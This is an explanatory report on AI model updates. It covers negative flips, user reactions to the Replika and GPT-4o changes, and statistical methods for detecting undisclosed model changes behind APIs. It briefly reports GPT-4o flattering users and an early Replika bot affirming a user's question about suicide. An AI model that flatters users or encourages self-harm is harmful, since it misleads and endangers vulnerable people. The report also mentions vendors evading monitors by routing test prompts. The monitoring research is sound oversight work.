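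For Llama on HellaSwag, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Compatibility and performance both improved, whereas Bansal and colleagues had found a trade-off between them. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. But the method slightly increased negative flips on HellaSwag for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, and in mathematics it lowered accuracy by 3 points and hardly changed flips for the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5. It could also carry the old model's biases into the new one, which the researchers did not examine.

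This method requires the weights of both models, so an operator that accesses a closed model through an API can't use it. That operator can still count negative flips on its own test cases before switching. The percentages above come from small models released in 2023 or earlier and should not be applied to current ones. They also count only changed answers and don't measure whether those changes would have led anyone to make a bad decision.

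### When the reasons change but the advice does not

Many AI systems explain their recommendations, and an update can change the explanation even when the recommendation stays the same. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested how people respond to such changes. Participants completed 15 tasks with one model, were told that it was being updated, and completed 15 more. Everyone received the same recommendations, and only the explanations in the second half differed between groups.

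In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. The model highlighted the two features that contributed most to its prediction, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After the update, one group saw the same features the old model would have highlighted, another usually saw one of the two replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. The second experiment used the same design for predicting loan defaults, with 394 people in one version and 412 in another.

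People noticed when the explanations changed, especially if they had understood the old ones. But Wang and Yin found that the change had no reliable effect on how often people's final decisions agreed with the model.

People's reported opinions of the model did change in the loan experiment. In one version, the old model relied on facts that people considered irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the updated model relied on sensible ones, such as income. Satisfaction rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in the group with the most changed explanations. When the update replaced sensible reasons with irrelevant ones, satisfaction fell by about the same amount. Reported trust moved in the same directions, but less clearly. In the mushroom experiment, where most people had no basis for judging the reasons, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably.

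A vendor that surveyed these users could therefore have seen satisfaction rise or fall while their reliance on the model stayed the same. Participants who thought the model's explanations had changed a lot also tended to believe it had become more accurate, although nobody had told them whether any answer was right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements. If so, announcing an update without describing its weaknesses could make people overconfident in it.

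The experiment also shows that it is hard to form an accurate belief about a model. The researchers chose the first 15 tasks so that the same three patterns kept recurring, then asked three questions about them. Across both experiments, only 330 of 1,167 people (28%) answered all three correctly. The other 72% knew less about the model, so an update could make less of their knowledge outdated.

### Do users notice, and does it help to tell them?

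*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023; final version 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced update. Its 252 participants searched for other photographs of the soldiers and civilians in American Civil War portraits. For each of eight searches, the software randomly chose one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, from 2017 and 2021, to supply a ranked list of possible matches, without telling participants which one.

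The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one only 20. The new one was also better at finding true matches and putting them near the top. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

Participants reported a change in 57% of comparisons where the model had changed and in about 62% of comparisons where it had not. This supports treating user complaints as weak evidence of an update. The task made comparison difficult, though, because almost every search used a different portrait and some portraits have more matches than others.

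Participants nevertheless rated the new model as more accurate, scoring it 34 and the old one 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They identified 62.6% of the true matches on their lists with the new model, compared with 56.1% with the old one. About 81% of the matches they claimed were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that a much better model improved people's performance only slightly.

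Their measure probably understates the improvement because it excludes matches that never appeared on the list. In the researchers' own test, the old model found 54% of the true matches and the new one found 76%. Multiplying these figures by the share of listed matches that participants identified with each model gives a rough estimate that participants found 30% of all matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. This suggests that people can benefit a good deal from an update they don't notice. Participants did only eight searches with a model that kept changing, so they had little chance to form the settled beliefs that made the update harmful in Bansal and colleagues' game.

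In a second study, the researchers told participants which model was new but not how it differed from the old one. Ten experienced users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, could switch between the two models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

They also formed contradictory theories about the models. One participant thought the new model could read words on the photographs. Two thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. Some preferred the old model's long lists because they enjoyed searching through them. Telling these users that a model was new prompted them to compare it with the old one but did not give them an accurate picture of either.

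None of these experiments measures how much it helps to tell users about an update. Wang and Yin told everyone. Mohanty and colleagues told nobody in their first study and everybody in their second, which involved different people and didn't measure whether their decisions were correct. Researchers could test this directly by letting people learn where one model fails, replacing it, and randomly assigning them to receive no notice, a notice that the model has changed, or a notice of where the new one fails. Comparing how many of the new model's errors each group missed would show how much each kind of notice helps.

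### From sorting boxes to using a chatbot

Bansal and colleagues deliberately simplified their game, and some of the simplifications probably exaggerate the harm an update would do to chatbot users. Marvin's errors followed a rule that players could learn from two or three visible features. A chatbot's errors rarely follow such a simple rule, so its users may know less about them, and an update would then make less of their knowledge outdated. Chatbot users can also judge many answers for themselves, whereas the players knew nothing about the objects. A programmer can run the code she receives, and someone asking about her own town may spot a wrong street name.

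Other simplifications make the harm look smaller. Players saw the result of every decision at once, so an outdated belief soon cost them money and they could correct it. The contract firm hears about a wrong cancellation date months later, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Players could also press a button that always revealed the right answer, with almost no effort. Checking a long legal summary takes time, and the person checking may miss the error.

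The compatibility score is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because somebody has to decide which answers are right. That is easy for a mathematics problem, but not for a letter of condolence or advice about a quarrel. People also keep finding new uses for a chatbot, so a score based on last month's questions may not cover what they ask next.

Even an unchanged chatbot can have a compatibility score below 1, because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time it is asked a question from a test set. If someone runs the set twice, about 10% of the questions it got right the first time will be wrong the second time, giving a score of about 0.90 without any update. A tester can allow for this by first running the old model twice, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

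## How do people respond when a familiar model is replaced?

A compatibility score counts correct answers, but many people also value a chatbot's manner, such as its humour or how it responds when they are upset. An update can take that away even if the new model gets more answers right. Most of the evidence comes from two cases. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users noticed both changes immediately, so the harm did not come from an unnoticed update.

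### Replika, February 2023

Luka markets its chatbot, Replika, as a caring companion. Roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with it, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data through Replika, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

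Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without alerting them. Companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote on social media that they were "in crisis", and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions.

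### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users lost access to GPT-4o at the same time. Within hours, people were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to press coverage quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

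Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company later said that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. From September, ChatGPT switched some sensitive messages to a different model, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

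On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so as planned on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. Old conversations remained, but newer models answered new messages in them.

### Counting unhappy posts

De Freitas and colleagues later studied both events in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the Czech news article *Z pohledu firmy se změnil produkt. Z pohledu uživatele možná někdo známý* (Centrum.cz), they analysed 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities and ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total. The share of negative posts rose by about 24.7 percentage points after the Replika change and by 13 points after the move to GPT-5. Talk of loss and requests for the old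 version also increased in both communities.

For the 2024 preprint, which covers only Replika, researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Software labelled each post positive, negative or neutral. The forums averaged 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before 3 February, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The negative share of each day's posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by about 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the rise.

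That 11-point rise is less than half the 24.7 points that Centrum.cz reports for the later paper. The later paper may have used different posts or classified them differently. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

A rise in the share of negative posts also doesn't show how many users were unhappy. Suppose 100 people post every day and 25 of them complain. After an update, another 50 people who normally only read the forum post complaints. The negative share doubles from 25% to 50% (75 of 150 posts), although none of the regular posters has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened with Replika, where the total number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. People who were content with the update, or who had left, had less reason to post.

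The timing also makes it unclear what people were reacting to. Luka removed the feature in response to the Italian order, and the researchers divided the posts by the date of that order, so some of the later posts may be reactions to the news from Italy. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o and got GPT-5 on the same day. A post complaining about GPT-5's answers would count as negative even if its author had no attachment to the old model.

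The emotion labels that software assigns to posts also need careful interpretation. Two of the researchers checked 100 Replika posts that the software had labelled sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer linked the sadness to losing their Replika altogether. Posts labelled joyful also increased, largely because people were joking about the new refusals or sharing ways around them.

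Centrum.cz reports more sadness and language of separation among Replika users, and more anger and surprise among ChatGPT users. It attributes this to what people use the two products for, which is plausible, since losing a partner would probably cause more sadness than losing a tool for writing reports. But the two events also differed in other ways, including what the company took away, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the relationship. Replika users were also angry. In the preprint, sadness was the most common emotion after the update, but its lead over anger could have been due to chance.

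Few posts showed signs of serious distress, even after the Replika update. Posts containing terms such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 (0.13% of all posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Even a few people in danger matter a great deal, and someone in a crisis may not post about it.

### Losing a tool and losing a friend

Lai looked more closely at what ChatGPT users said they had lost. She collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them.

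| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on GPT-4o for work only | 99 | 6.7% |
| Emotional attachment only | 309 | 20.9% |
| Both | 93 | 6.3% |
| Neither | 981 | 66.2% |

People who depended on GPT-4o for work had the same problem as in the earlier examples. They had learned its quirks, written prompts to suit it and built their routines around its output. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". These users knew the model had changed, so they were unlikely to trust GPT-5 where only GPT-4o had been reliable, but they still had to find out where GPT-5 was reliable while they worked.

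Better answers did not matter to people who were attached to GPT-4o. Some had named their chatbot and believed that it existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. A vendor can help business customers by documenting how a new model differs, but that would do little for someone who thinks a friend has gone.

The table cannot show how common either kind of user is, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and all of them used a protest hashtag. A company that rewrote its prompts without posting about it would not appear in the data, so the study probably understates dependence at work.

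Lai also argues that taking away the choice of model turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also used the language of rights, choice or consent, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with few or no words like "forced". She treats this as suggestive because 31 posts is very few. A simpler possible explanation is that people already thinking about their rights are more likely to describe a change as forced.

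### What two weeks' notice achieved

OpenAI removed GPT-4o abruptly in August 2025 and again, with 15 days' notice, in February 2026. The second removal caused more protest, which suggests that surprise was not the main grievance. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting spiked in August and reached its highest level around the February retirement.

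The notice may still have helped. In August the protesters were just finding each other, and OpenAI gave way within days. By February they had been organised for six months, the removal looked final, and the announcement had given them a deadline to campaign against. The remaining users were also likely to be the most attached, since others had had half a year to move on. Because the two protests differed in so many ways, the number of posts cannot show whether the notice made the loss easier for any one person.

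People's demands suggest that the timetable for replacing GPT-4o was not their main complaint. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored. People asked for a fairer transition, including longer notice or an adequate replacement, in only 12%, and for compensation in 1%. These figures are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, and had not yet tested how reliably it sorted the demands.

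Two weeks' notice gave people time to save conversations, try other models on their own work and say goodbye. It corrected their belief about which model would be answering, but they could not learn from it where the next model would fail, and it could not make that model behave like GPT-4o.

De Freitas and colleagues tested another remedy, letting users return to the old version. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and rejecting. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. Participants then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

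| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Being offered the old version helped people when their AI companion turned cold, but they still expected to mourn far more than if nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the offer made them feel slightly worse. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference. A vendor that offers the old version after every minor update could therefore cause some of the worry it wants to prevent.

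Improvements can upset people too. In another experiment, the team randomly assigned 302 users to imagine one of three updates to their companion. The average mourning score was 14 for an update that changed nothing, 21 for one that made the companion better at understanding language, and 40 for one that let it talk with thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. Participants only imagined these updates, so their answers show what they expected to feel, which may differ from what they would feel after a real one.

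*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found immediate increases in anxiety, grief and suicide-related language on Reddit. A lack of support during the transition was correlated with several of the worse reactions, but this may be because companies that offer little support also make harsher changes.

### Whether to keep the old model

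Users have a reasonable claim to some continuity. They have spent months learning how a model behaves, many of them pay for it, and the vendor alone decides when to retire it. Wu points out that large organisations can protect themselves through contracts and technical staff, which individuals and small firms usually lack. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for relationships with its chatbots to end. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

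A vendor cannot improve every old model indefinitely. OpenAI wrote that retiring models let it "focus on improving the models most people use today", as quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Even so, that would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI counted users of the free version, who could not select GPT-4o, the figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could.

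The more serious reason for withdrawing a model is that it may harm the people most attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, whose April update had already shown how easily it could start flattering users. In a public remark that November, which Wu reproduces, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The same product can also both comfort and endanger its users. Scientific American describes a researcher who found many posts praising an early version of Replika for its support, but also one from a user who had asked whether it would be good to kill themselves and was told "it would, yes".

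Users' grief over losing a model does not show whether it was good for them. A lonely person who had found real comfort in GPT-4o would protest at losing it, and so would someone who had become dependent on it or whose delusion it had encouraged. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards the attachment as a safety concern because it can lead users to defend a model that should be withdrawn. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts the risk that a company will discontinue a companion among the product's harmful traits. On that view, the vendor is responsible for both the attachment and the discontinuation. To find out whether a withdrawal helped or hurt users, researchers would have to follow the same people for months before and after it, including those who never post.

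The reason for withdrawing a model also affects how much notice a vendor should give. If the model is dangerous, every extra week leaves people exposed to it, but a vendor that is only saving money or effort can wait. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for six months after describing GPT-5 as safer in this respect, then cited low use when it retired GPT-4o. That does not look like an emergency, and it weakens the case for giving only two weeks' notice. Luka had a regulator's deadline, but it could still have told users on the day why their companions had begun to refuse them.

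## How can an outsider tell whether a model has changed?

The changes to Replika and GPT-4o were obvious to users, but most changes to a model are less so, and people's impressions are a poor way to detect them because chance alone produces complaints. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a day, and 5% of its answers are bad every day. The average person gets one bad answer a day, but about 1,600 people get four or more. Some of them will conclude that the model has got worse, and the next day a mostly different 1,600 people will get four or more bad answers.

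People also change what they ask. Someone who asks for short emails at first and long reports later will probably see more failures from the same model. Complaints can also prompt more complaints, as may have happened with ChatGPT's swearing.

### GPT-4's "laziness" in late 2023

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Digital Trends reproduced a post from 28 November by a user who had asked for a table and got only the first three lines. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th", and said the laziness wasn't intentional.

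An archived copy confirms the wording of OpenAI's statement, but there is only OpenAI's word that it is true. Even if true, it only rules out a new model after 11 November. The version already in place by then could have been lazier than the one before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* identifies that version as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that users had been complaining for months. OpenAI also didn't mention the system prompt or anything else around the model.

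In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable quotes, OpenAI said that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. A complaint in December could therefore have been an accurate report of a change made weeks earlier. The following February, Sam Altman announced that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). This suggests that OpenAI had found something to fix, so the complaints may have been justified even if OpenAI's statement was true.

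Some users had a stranger theory, that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people work less in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated May and 477 times with one dated December. In his results, which Willison quotes, the average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million attempts.

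Science Times (2023) reported that Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, considered Lynch's test flawed and could not reproduce the result with 240 answers. If he collected 240 for each month, he had roughly a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as Lynch's, so his failure to find one is substantial evidence against it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the theory unproven. Lynch had at least compared two sets of answers to the same task, which few of the people complaining had done.

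### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical question. For any prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. A tester can't see these probabilities, but can collect answers from the old and present versions and check whether they differ more than chance would explain if the probabilities were the same.

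A tester can compare a service's current answers with answers it gave at an earlier date. To check whether a company is hosting an open model faithfully, the tester can instead run the published weights and use those answers as the reference.

Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, often 5%. The test's power is the share of real changes it detects at that rate. A 5% rate may be tolerable for one test, but someone who ran a separate test every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter rule.

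The most familiar method is to repeat a benchmark and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. Scores measure something users care about, but they record only whether each answer was right, so two models that fail in different ways can get similar scores. Gao and colleagues describe two versions of Llama 3.1 that both scored under 10% on a programming test, although one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

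Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. Its developer gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' own method compares the text of the answers, so nobody has to grade them. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each version. The answers were up to 50 tokens long. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the method counts the positions where both have the same token.

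If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as two old ones resemble each other. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at only 9. If we leave out a scaling step, the distance between the two sets is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It should be close to 0 if the model hasn't changed.

A permutation test can show whether a distance of 6 between the old and new answers is surprisingly large. The tester pools the answers, divides them at random into two groups and calculates the distance between the groups, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a distance of 6 or more. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the original distance.

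With its false alarm rate set at 5%, the method had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. The team also fine-tuned a Llama model on code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. The method detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, which supports the earlier point that training for one kind of task affects others.

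In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints across nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Each endpoint was one model as served by one company. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the team didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

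Some of the differences between the hosts' versions of Llama and Meta's weights were as large as those between Llama and another developer's model. But the tests couldn't show whether the cause was quantization, a hidden prompt or a mistake in the settings. They also covered only one point in time, so they don't show how often the hosts made changes.

Each test cost under $1. That is cheap for a single check, but hourly monitoring of many endpoints would be expensive.

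### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost of detecting changes by looking at probabilities instead of text. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. The text shows only the token it picked, but some APIs also return the logprobs (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, −0.20 means about 82%, and −1.80 means about 17%.

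The method, logprob tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with its logprobs.
2. Repeat the request, because the logprobs vary slightly even when nothing has changed. The laboratory tests used ten requests per sample.
3. Calculate the mean logprob of each token. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest logprob on that list.
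4. Collect a second sample later and calculate its means in the same way.
5. For each token, take the absolute difference between the old and new means. The average of these differences is S.
6. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would give an S at least as large.

Written as a formula, with n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |old mean − new mean|

For example, suppose the lists contain only two tokens. Their mean logprobs were −0.20 and −1.80, and are now −0.35 and −1.50. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so S = (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225. The first token's probability has fallen from about 82% to 70%, and the second's has risen from about 17% to 22%.

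The tester then pools the 20 responses and divides them at random 1,000 times. If only 4 of those divisions give an S of 0.225 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester can conclude that something has changed. On a service whose logprobs normally vary a lot, 300 divisions might give an S that high, and the same result would be very weak evidence of a change.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change that affects how it reads contracts, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the model. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

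### How the three methods compare

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five small open models and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The smallest alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

AUC here is the chance that a method gives a larger difference between the original and an altered model than between the original and itself, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

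| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark (100 algebra questions) | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. A round is one "x", all 100 questions or all 25 passages, so a sample of ten rounds would take ten hours to collect.

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap considerably, so cost is the clearer advantage of logprob tracking. In some of the experiments, it was also more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the benchmark detected removals reliably only at one in 16 and Model Equality Testing at one in two. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. Many of these alterations were smaller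 than the ones Gao and colleagues had tried, which is probably why Model Equality Testing scored worse here than its 77.4% power would suggest.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The method was cheap enough for Chauvin and colleagues to use on 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers. They sent each endpoint an "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 providers. That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

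To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The S of 0.225 in the example above would not have counted, however small its p-value, so the 37 probably leave out many smaller changes.

The rate of change varied considerably between providers. Fireworks had 9 changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19, although at the average rate it would have had about six over the same total monitoring time. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which Chauvin and colleagues think users might reasonably expect to be more stable. This does not show that open-weight models change more often, because most of the monitored endpoints served them.

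The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the researchers had no independent record of when the models had changed, so they could not calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes they had missed.

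At least one of the changes looks harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens in the list changed but the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back.

### Models that return no logprobs

Most services can't be monitored this way. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned logprobs. Vendors can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

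Two months after the logprob paper, much of the same team published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the model's text output. B3IT looks for border inputs, which are prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most likely token. But when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can decide between them, until a small change to the model breaks the tie.

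An outsider can check for a change by repeating a prompt to which the model gives varying answers. For example, a model might answer "the" 26 times and "a" 24 times in 50 requests, then answer "the" every time after a slight change to the model makes that word more likely. A tester can find such prompts by sending many one-token inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

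B3IT normally uses five border inputs and sends each one three times per check. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three requests will return the same token a quarter of the time by chance. This would happen for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly monitoring costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, though some reasoning models required extra tokens.

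They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. An operator who didn't read the changelog would have been using the new model under the old name.

A newer method asks models to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each model favours different options. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question. They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models whose costs they analysed, a check cost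 between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar method that uses single-token answers.

Those results come from replacing one model with another, because Miao and colleagues were trying to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model. A minor update to the same model would probably be harder to detect. Gao and colleagues found that swapping models was much easier to detect than quantizing one.

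### Changes that are not updates

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends a model 800 short requests every few hours and combines the evidence from successive checks. In December 2025, it detected a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider. The new hardware had changed the model's answers enough to trigger an alarm, although nobody had reported a change to the model.

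Some services trigger alarms almost constantly. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model on DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the same model on the service run by Moonshot, its developer, detected none. A host that spreads requests across different kinds of machines could produce this pattern without updating anything.

*AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's hidden system prompt can also make text-based tests wrongly indicate that the provider has substituted another model. It proposes examining which software tools the model selects instead. Miao and colleagues also found that changing a model's configuration could make their test reject it, even though the model was the same. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for legitimate differences in how companies serve a model. Its test met its false-alarm standard on all 26 ordinary honest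 endpoints checked, and could still detect a substitute that answered only 10% of requests.

Whether a detected change counts as a false alarm depends on what the tester wants to know. A new system prompt doesn't matter to a customer checking whether a reseller is cheating, but it does matter to an operator whose software depends on the form of the answers.

Vendors could settle some of this by identifying the exact configuration behind each response. OpenAI's older API has a field for this, called system_fingerprint. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 fingerprint values between March and May 2026, using the same account, prompt and settings. Each of the six model names they requested returned between 37 and 223 different values, even when the name was a dated snapshot. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its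 newer API doesn't include it.

The changing values don't show that the answers changed. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 values in those two months, but Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its logprobs. Although the two periods don't overlap, the contrast suggests that many of the configurations OpenAI distinguishes behave almost identically. An operator that investigated every new value would waste a lot of time.

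### From an alarm to an explanation

If the contract firm had monitored its model with logprob tracking, it might have learned within a day or so that something had changed, but it would not have learned that cancellation dates had become unreliable. S measures how far the probabilities after "x" have moved, and an update that makes no difference to contracts could still produce a large S.

An alarm is still useful because the firm can use it to decide when to run more expensive tests. If its agreement with the vendor allows it, the firm could rerun its hundred old contracts after each alarm and have someone check every date and price. Chauvin and colleagues recommend this combination of cheap monitoring and closer investigation. The firm should also rerun the contracts occasionally without an alarm, since a monitor can miss changes.

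Some changes are almost impossible to detect with a fixed prompt. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 applied only to requests about developing frontier models, so it would not have affected the answer to the prompt "x". A vendor could also recognise a monitor's prompts and send them to the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

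These methods also need an API, so they can miss a change that affects only the vendor's own products. Sending an "x" through the API every hour would not have revealed the caching bug in Claude Code, or the sycophantic version of GPT-4o while it was available only in ChatGPT.

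## Does pinning a version protect an operator?

Pinning a version is meant to keep model changes from reaching an operator's software, whereas monitoring can show the operator that a change has happened. Pinning largely protects against replaced weights until the vendor retires the pinned snapshot, on a date the vendor chooses. It protects less against changes elsewhere in the system.

### What a model name promises

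A program that requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 gets that snapshot from OpenAI, while one that leaves off the date and requests gpt-5 gets whichever snapshot the alias points to that day.

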